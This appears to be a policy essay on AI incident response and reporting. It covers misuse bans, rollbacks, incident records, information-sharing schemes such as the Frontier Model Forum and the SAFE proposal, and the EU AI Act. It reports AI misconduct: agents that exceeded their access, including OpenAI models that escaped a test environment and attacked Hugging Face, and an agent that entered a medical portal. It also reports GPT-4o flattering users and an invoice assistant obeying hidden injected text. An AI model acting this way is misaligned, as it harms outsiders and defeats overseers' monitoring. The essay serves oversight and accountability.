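Suspension is the most precise measure, but its speed helps little if the developer finds the misuse late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole a company's API key (the credential that lets its software use a model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer can cancel a key in moments, but this also stops the rightful owner's products from working until someone installs a new key.

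Developers also have to decide whether to ban suspects immediately or watch them first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* puts investigation and attribution before the ban. Watching can reveal linked accounts and methods, but each day of it may also mean more victims. In one cybercrime case, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, then built a classifier to find similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. Banning immediately seems better when a crime is under way, provided someone has saved the evidence.

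Unlike a ban, a stricter filter doesn't close anyone's account, but it can frustrate many users who have done nothing wrong. On a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, wrongly blocking an extra 0.5% would stop about 50,000 harmless conversations daily. A stricter filter therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure while engineers work on a narrower fix.

How quickly a developer can roll back to an earlier version depends largely on preparation. During one outage, OpenAI engineers sent traffic back to the standard deployment at 5:18 p.m., and the service recovered by about 5:19. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025 took the company around 24 hours. A developer can shorten the wait by keeping the old model loaded on spare servers, but it then pays for machines that are idle on most days.

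### When the weights are public

None of these measures works on an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because deleting the original files leaves the copies untouched. After the GPT-4o rollback, Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have done the same with an open model. A developer may be able to end a user's licence. A law-abiding company would probably then stop using the model, but a fraudster would not.

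The developer can still take down its official copy and ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove theirs. It can publish a corrected version with a notice explaining the fault, contact the business users it knows about, and release a filter for deployers to put in front of the old model.

How much a corrected version helps depends on the fault. If a model flatters people or gets drug doses wrong, most deployers will want the corrected version and many will install it. But people who use a model to write malware will prefer the version they have if the corrected one is worse at it.

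The developer's strongest option is therefore to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, and release the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This should reveal faults that appear in ordinary use, though probably not those that emerge only after someone has removed the safeguards. Open weights do have one advantage here, since deployers choose when to change versions and a bad update can't reach them automatically.

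### Repairing the fault and telling people

After a repair, engineers should test at least two things, that the original failure and close variations of it no longer occur and that ordinary requests still work. A few tests without a failure are weak evidence that the fault is fixed. To be 95% confident that it now occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure.

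Past incidents are a good source of tests. After incidents involving a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. A developer that trains against such tests should keep some incidents out of training, or the model may learn to avoid only the failures already recorded.

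People affected by an incident need to hear about it early because they can do things the developer can't, such as changing passwords or warning their own customers. Mediafax reports a case in which notification was slow. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal and opened public and private files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

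The incident went unnoticed for 54 days, and the government did not learn of it for another 30. The delay in telling the government is harder to excuse than the failure to detect the incident, although a developer needs some time to establish what an agent affected. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expected its review to last several months. Some laws set deadlines for such notices.

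### Looking for the cause

In a root-cause analysis, investigators keep asking why until they reach something the organisation can change. The invoice assistant sent out a client's documents because it obeyed hidden text. It could send them because the firm let it email any address. Suppose the firm allowed that because nobody reviewed the assistant's permissions when the email function was added. Investigators who stop at the hidden text will recommend a filter for it, but those who reach the missing review will recommend a permissions review for every new feature, which might also prevent quite different accidents.

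The findings should then change the developer's risk assessment. Before the September breach, OpenAI had a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for its training run. According to a company statement quoted by Business Standard, the safety case relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The breach disproved the first. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then found other cases that its monitoring had not always flagged at the expected severity, which undermined the second. Blocking one route to the internet would not have repaired the safety case, so the company also paused other work with its most capable models and retested the restrictions.

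### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company dated each stage of its response:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, and completed it on Friday.
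- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching early use and feedback from users, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** They began restoring the previous version. This took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

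Some users therefore had the update for about five days, though it was milder towards the end. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update generally did well on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

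The A/B test results were not a fully independent check on the update. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to score well on them. A larger A/B test would probably have led OpenAI to the same mistake and made it more confident in the result.

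OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. Engineers would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes to establish which ones mattered. This is slow and expensive, so developers can often identify only a probable root cause.

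OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates, which it had not done in April. It changed its risk assessment too, because it had not fully appreciated how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's guidelines for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI thus had a written rule but no release test for whether a model followed it. The software developer Simon Willison found the company's first explanation thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

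That praise is fair, but OpenAI didn't say whether the update had harmed anyone or estimate how many people it had harmed. Without that information, it isn't clear whether the update would count as an incident or a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI.

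OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. The company closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for a referral to the police.

OpenAI also has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary did not say when the attacker had opened the account or what she had used it for.

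By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The criteria now allowed for dangerous users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June account today, it would refer the account to the police.

She dated the work with the experts to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the attack. But she did not mention anyone reviewing earlier bans under the new criteria. Such a review would take a lot of work, and it is possible only if the provider has kept the conversations. It would still be sensible to do one whenever a developer lowers a threshold for danger to life, starting with the accounts that came closest to the old threshold.

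A threat is easier to see in old messages once we know what their author went on to do. A lower threshold for referring users to the police will also send officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting their anger, and for some of them the visit itself could be dangerous. No one can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. But the case does show that a ban achieves little when the danger lies outside the service, since it blocks only one account and the person can open another.

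OpenAI promised to improve how it detects returning users, establish direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### What to write down

A good incident record lets someone who wasn't there understand what happened and why people acted as they did. The firm in the invoice example might write the following.

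| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times | Theft on 11 February; researcher's report on 16 March at 16:20; email function off on 17 March at 09:40 and back on 19 March; theft discovered on 19 March |
| Versions | Assistant 4.2, the laboratory's January model, standing instructions of 3 February |
| Prompts and actions | Invoice with hidden text; assistant opened 11 documents and sent them to an outside address |
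| Severity | Level 2 on 16 March; level 1 from 19 March, because a customer had lost documents |
| Decisions | On-call engineer turned off email; head of security approved its return |
| Remedy | Accountant must approve new recipients; the original attack and 200 variations failed in testing |
| Follow-up | Firm told the customer, the laboratory and the data protection authority on 20 March; head of product to introduce permissions reviews by 30 April |

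The change of severity is worth keeping because it shows when the firm learned the problem was worse than it thought. Reasons for decisions also belong in the record, including decisions to do nothing. If reviewers write down why they did not call the police, a later investigator can judge them on what they knew at the time. The follow-up needs a date and a person responsible for it, or it probably won't get done.

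Developers can draw conclusions from many incident records together that no single record could support. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarized the activity on each. It concluded that users' ability to orchestrate an operation had become a better indicator of danger than their technical skill, and updated its classifiers accordingly.

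Questions 23 and 23A of version 2.0 concern records like these. The OECD gives incident logs, root-cause reports and tracking systems as examples. Organisations may also add their escalation thresholds, which are the points at which staff must inform senior leaders or outsiders.

The most useful thresholds cover how long a report has waited as well as how severe the incident is. A firm could require staff to tell a director about any injury, any leak that affects more than 100 people and any report that has gone unanswered for a week. The last rule would have helped the second invoice firm, whose warning sat in a queue for months without anyone giving it a severity level.

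### Practising the response

Incident response plans tend to contain mistakes that nobody notices until they try to follow them. For example, the only person with the password to shut the system down may be on holiday, or the emergency number may belong to someone who has left the company. A team can find such mistakes in an afternoon by working through an invented incident, which security staff call an incident response exercise.

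In ISACA's annual survey, 71% of European organisations had not run any exercise for AI incidents (Mascellino, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, September 2026). The worldwide figure was 64% (Hinton, *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, 2026). Only 8% of respondents worldwide reported regular AI exercises, and a further 17% included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises.

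ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,888 people working in cybersecurity, 494 of them in Europe. With a random sample of 494, the margin of error on the 71% would be about four percentage points. National results are less precise. The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* puts the share without exercises at 49% in India, but only 147 respondents were Indian, which would double the margin.

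The survey is a better guide to ordinary companies than to AI developers. Respondents described their employers' practices from memory, and someone in a large company may not know about an exercise in another department. The exercises also covered AI-enabled phishing, in which criminals use AI to trick staff, and which can happen even when the victim's own AI systems are working perfectly. ISACA sells training in AI security, so it has an interest in finding that companies are unprepared.

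Even so, a large share of these security teams would probably face their first AI incident without having practised for one. The OECD's questionnaire won't show which respondents have practised, because an organisation can tick the box for incident response plans in question 11 without having tested them.

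## How information about incidents and misuse is shared

An incident record mainly helps the organisation that keeps it. In the invoice example, the software firm told those directly concerned about the theft, but a competitor whose software had the same flaw would have heard nothing. Under Action 4 of the code, developers should share information responsibly, but what counts as responsible depends on the audience. Another developer can use the exact prompt that defeated a safeguard to test its own model. A newspaper reader needs to know what happened and whom it hurt, and printing the prompt would mostly help people who want to try it.

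### Four channels

| Channel | What the sender provides | Who sees it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public misuse reports | Cases that the provider has chosen and written up | Everyone, including criminals | Perhaps tips or criticism |
| Confidential exchange between companies | Attack methods, flaws and signs of particular attackers | Members bound by an agreement | Similar information from other members |
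| Reports to authorities | Facts about an event, usually one that meets a legal threshold | A regulator or other public body | Questions, advice or sometimes an order |
| Public incident databases | Short descriptions of events, often based on news stories | Everyone | Patterns across companies, if enough people contribute |

Public misuse reports are the most visible way of sharing this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists at least six that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. Other companies can learn from the methods these reports describe, but the provider decides which cases to publish.

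These reports are also mostly about misuse by users. It is harder for a company to publicise its own model's misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases and published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

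### A common form for describing incidents

Descriptions of incidents are hard to combine if every organisation writes them in its own way. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common list of 29 criteria, drawn from four existing schemes that include a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. The schemes contained 88 criteria between them. The common list keeps the ten that appeared in at least three schemes and adds 19 to fill gaps.

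Developers, users, regulators and victims can all use the form. Seven criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system was involved, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is reporting and how they are connected to the incident;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic.

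The form uses the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard. Its severity scale starts at hazard, so people can use it to report both the parcel company's near miss and the later thefts.

The optional criteria include the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it. Leaving these optional is sensible for victims, who may not know whose model was inside a chatbot. But a report with only the mandatory details may not reveal which product failed or when, and two people could report the same event without anyone noticing. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more criteria mandatory. For developers' reports, the date and version would be good first additions, since a developer should know both.

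An organisation uses the Hiroshima questionnaire to describe its practices, normally once a year, and the incident form to describe a single event. For example, the invoice firm would state in the questionnaire that it keeps logs and has a channel for outside reports. On the incident form, it would explain that a hidden instruction made its assistant send 11 of a customer's documents to a thief.

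Perset and colleagues suggest examining how the incident framework fits with the G7's reporting framework. The two would be more useful together, since readers could compare a firm's stated practices with what went wrong. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire doesn't ask firms for a form about each incident.

### What the news leaves out

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which collects cases from the press. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then sorts the AI cases by harm, severity, industry and other characteristics. A great advantage of this method is that it doesn't require companies to cooperate.

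AIM's weakness is that it only includes incidents that become news. The parcel thefts would appear only if a reporter learned about them and found out that a chatbot had given away the addresses. The invoice theft and most near misses would probably never appear. Applicants whom a recruitment tool unfairly rejects may not know that they have anything to tell a reporter.

AIM's data are also better evidence of what the press covers than of how often AI causes harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If the share for child safety doubles, more children may have come to harm, but newspapers may also have followed one long trial or covered other subjects less.

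Other databases rely on volunteers. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and people review them before publication. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. For example, a news story may report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose but omit the model's version and the instructions it was following.

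The OECD planned to let people submit incidents to AIM directly, using the common form. This would add cases that no newspaper covered, although somebody would have to remove false and duplicate reports. Direct submission would help most if developers submitted cases too, because they have the technical details that journalists can't get.

### What frontier developers tell one another

Developers of the most advanced models share information confidentially mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate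 them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve their monitoring or tests.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They have also developed guidance and test data for prompts about biology and hacking that could have either a good or a bad purpose. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it hasn't published how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them or whether all six contributed, so outsiders can't tell which members regularly share information and which only receive it.

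The agreement's scope is also narrow. It probably would not have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, even though other developers also train on user ratings. The parcel company, like other deployers, isn't a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to add more frontier developers and explore sharing information with governments.

Members also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Sharing this information is partly a safety measure, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the three companies' revenue. Companies probably find it easiest to share information when the same activity harms them all.

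The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about a particular event. It warns that companies will share less if what they tell their peers can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It also prefers voluntary channels for near misses, because broad reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. The Forum's members would be subject to those duties, so they benefit from keeping them narrow.

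### SAFE, a proposed exchange for agent incidents

A broader exchange of information may develop from an incident in July 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share their work. Days later, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs the alliance.

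In August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to learn from incidents and near misses without assigning blame. Members would have to report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and permissions.

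Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out most of the timetable, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the deadline for customers:

- tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate;
- give an update on repairs within 90 days.

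Under the draft, a member would have to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain what happened. That is a good rule, because otherwise a company could dismiss an attack on a real business as a test that went wrong.

SAFE would also cover cases that vulnerability disclosure handles badly. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it shouldn't have. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes cases where an agent tried to cross a boundary and failed.

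The main doubt is who will take part. The alliance has more than 100 members, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not among them. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, acknowledged that some members would ask whether sharing was best for their own company. The alliance could still learn much from companies that deploy agents, but model developers know most about why their models misbehave.

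Those developers do join other collective projects. In June, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped launch Akrites, which Linux Foundation (2026) describes as a joint effort to fix and disclose flaws in important open-source software. Reporting a flaw in someone else's program is less embarrassing than reporting a failure of one's own model. The same three companies also planned a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

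### How far aviation is a model

The Linux Foundation cites aviation as a model for SAFE. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine American industries, including aviation, healthcare, rail, dams and pesticides, to test such comparisons. It describes reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the SAFE draft.

| Dimension | Main options | SAFE draft |
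|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, governments and others | Members report to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Agents that attack outsiders, and breaches of confidential data |
| How far the danger has progressed | From a hazard to actual harm | Harm and some near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary to join, with duties for members |
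| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential first report |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Analysis, recommendations and some publication |

The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. People report their mistakes more freely when nobody will punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold companies to account needs names and the power to act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* therefore suggests one system for collecting candid reports and another for accountability.

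American aviation separates incident reporting from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others voluntarily report problems. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish the people who file them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

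When the railways copied this system, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. So a trusted administrator and a promise of confidentiality are not enough to get companies to join and stay.

In incident reporting, the AI industry may turn out to be more like rail than aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake can gain protection against losing a licence, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and may risk a job by reporting. Some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes depend on labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack. AI developers would also have to discuss technology they compete on.

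Justin Boitano of Nvidia has compared the software around an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Like a flight recorder, an agent's log can help reconstruct events, but it may also contain a customer's contracts or medical history. The company under investigation may own the only copy of the log and may have configured the software to record very little.

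Aviation's practice of studying near misses applies better to AI. In one hospital study cited in the same paper, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Hospitals that studied only the major cases would have ignored almost all of the reported incidents. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar proportions, but the parcel company could have prevented its thefts if it had learned from the earlier joke.

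### How far medicine is a model

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for a system like the one the US Food and Drug Administration uses to find side effects after a drug goes on sale. Developers would have to report a small, clearly defined set of severe events, while users and other companies could report anything else voluntarily. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also combines mandatory and voluntary reports, and adds reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

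The FDA's experience is a good reason to make some reports compulsory. One analysis estimated that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. The medical comparison is also apt for rare harms, which testing before release can miss.

In other ways, chatbots are not much like drugs. A drug's composition should stay the same for years, but a developer may change a model several times a year. A doctor often sees the patient and knows which side effects to expect, but someone who gets bad financial advice from a chatbot may never realise it was wrong and has no obvious person to tell.

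The cause of harm is difficult to establish for both drugs and AI systems. People who take a heart drug already have a higher risk of heart attacks, and people who confide in a chatbot may already be in distress. To judge whether the product made things worse, investigators need to know how many similar people used it without harm.

Gailmard and colleagues say that incident reports need to be accompanied by usage statistics. Suppose one assistant has 400 million users and 40 reports of serious harm, while another has 2 million users and 10 reports. The first will get more press coverage, but the second has 50 times as many reports per user. Even that comparison could mislead if the second company made reporting easier.

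Pesticide incident reporting may be the best comparison for AI. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and state governments each see some of the harm from pesticides, and American authorities collect reports from all of them. Similarly, a teacher, a bank and a hospital might notice a fault in a chatbot before its developer does. A system that accepted reports only from developers would miss that information.

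### Reasons to keep quiet

Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents. If a developer reports that its chatbot encouraged a dangerous diet, an injured user's lawyer may quote the report in court. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which makes their investigations worse.

Legal protection is the usual way to encourage incident reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that regulators should protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. SAFE has no formal protection of this kind, although an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been very little pushback.

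If reporting brings legal protection, a company could escape responsibility simply by reporting what it did. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly, but not those guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct. Under a narrower rule that protected only the report, an injured user couldn't quote it in court but could still sue using medical records and a copy of the conversation. That seems fairer, although some victims would struggle to prove their case without the developer's account.

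Anonymity helps users and employees, who may fear retaliation, more than it helps large developers. In a group of six AI companies, a mention of an unusual feature or a release date may be enough to identify the sender, whereas an anonymous report from one of thousands of pilots is hard to trace.

Trade secrets are a problem because an outsider may need a model's hidden instructions or details of its training to understand a failure. Companies can often describe the pattern of the failure without those details, and when they can't, the Forum's limits on how shared information can be used help. Competitors that exchange information must also comply with antitrust law, and the Forum designed its legal arrangements to meet that requirement.

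Privacy is a harder problem for SAFE, because the prompts its members would preserve may contain customers' personal information. A member could keep the original evidence and send the others a reconstruction with invented names and documents, like the researcher's imaginary clients in the invoice example.

A detailed report can show others how to repeat an attack. One remedy is to delay publication until the flaw is fixed, as in ordinary vulnerability disclosure. If no complete fix exists, a company can publish the effects and the available defences while sharing the working attack only in confidence. Any delay should have an end date or a review date, or it may become permanent.

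### Incidents that no one has to report

A company may have no legal duty to report even a serious event. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that Californian officials said the attack fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reports. The paper recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and testing safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

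This conflicts with the Forum's preference for voluntary sharing of near misses. The Forum is right that a regulator couldn't use a report about every odd thing an agent does. But break-ins at other companies are rare and serious enough that reporting all of them would hardly overwhelm anyone, and the SAFE draft already contains a workable definition.

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot in which countries would agree on incident categories and exchange information securely. AsiaOne reports that he wanted to include failures and near misses that users notice, because most knowledge about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers. He also urged countries to build on existing work, and the OECD's 29 criteria would be an obvious place to start.

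The proposal followed a declaration by national leaders that called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the leaders of the United States and China had not signed the declaration. A pilot among the signatories might therefore depend on American and Chinese developers choosing to take part.

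## How other codes and laws set the same duties

An international pilot like the one Singapore proposed would add to several existing schemes. Since 2023, companies have signed at least four other sets of voluntary commitments on advanced AI, and the European Union and three American states have turned some of the same practices into law. The laws fill several gaps in the Hiroshima code, including its lack of deadlines and thresholds. But they bind far fewer organisations than could follow the code, and most of the events they require organisations to report are much more serious than the invoice and parcel thefts.

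### The other voluntary texts

Seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. They accepted that models may still have weaknesses after thorough testing, and committed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report them, or to add AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. The G7 code of October 2023 has almost the same list but only encourages developers to consider it, so the White House text is firmer on outside reports. But it contains no commitment to monitor released systems or record incidents. Its commitments about particular models also cover only generative models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so a company could leave out everything it was already selling.

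Canada's government published a code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. It divides duties between developers and "managers", the firms that run a system. Managers should monitor the system for harmful uses and effects, partly through third-party feedback, and tell the developer or restrict use as needed. Developers should keep a database of reported incidents and provide updates.

Under Canada's code, the parcel company would have told its software supplier about the thefts, which is probably the quickest way to protect the supplier's other customers. The Hiroshima code has no such link between the firm that sees the harm and the firm that can fix the cause.

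In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Zhipu, a Chinese developer that could not submit a Hiroshima report because of where it is based. The companies promised to assess risks throughout a system's life and to publish the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. The Hiroshima code has nothing as definite as this last promise. But the Seoul text has little on events after release. The companies listed rewards for outsiders who report problems among their good practices, and they made no commitment on incidents.

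Companies made two further commitments at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the companies would contribute "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills, according to the Daily Excelsior. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that they also committed to evaluations in more languages and contexts.

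Neither commitment covers incidents, misuse or outside reports. The usage data could still help with all three because, as Gailmard and colleagues pointed out, incident counts are hard to interpret without figures on use.

Of these four texts, only Canada's covers both monitoring after release and incident records. None has a deadline.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants, assessing borrowers and controlling critical infrastructure. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In the Hiroshima questionnaire's terms, this is usually the application developer.

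Under Article 72, a provider must have a written plan for monitoring its system after release, and must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. Providers and deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. This requirement fills the Hiroshima code's gap on logs, at least for high-risk systems.

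Article 73 covers serious incidents, in which a system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. While it investigates, it may switch the system off, but it must tell the authority before altering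 the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The EU also requires deployers that identify a serious incident to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Such duties are voluntary in Canada, but the EU has made them compulsory for a narrower set of systems.

All this was due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before, the EU published a set of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed most of the high-risk rules. In it, lawmakers blame late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

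December 2027 is the sensible date to plan for the duties to monitor and report, although the postponement doesn't directly cover them. It covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while the duties are in Articles 72 and 73, in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, they began on time in August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and a provider can hardly owe them before the postponed article that defines those systems applies.

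Even then, many products will be exempt. According to Cuatrecasas, if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling others without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. The provider of a recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore go years without a legal duty to report the harm the tool does. Frequent software changes will eventually bring many products under the rules, but providers now have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

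The same amendments strengthen enforcement in one respect. The European Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to keep any data they need, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such an order would override a 30-day deletion policy. The AI Office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable article. For systems it doesn't supervise, penalties for a missed incident report depend more on national law, because the Act's own list of offences that carry fines of that size doesn't include Article 73.

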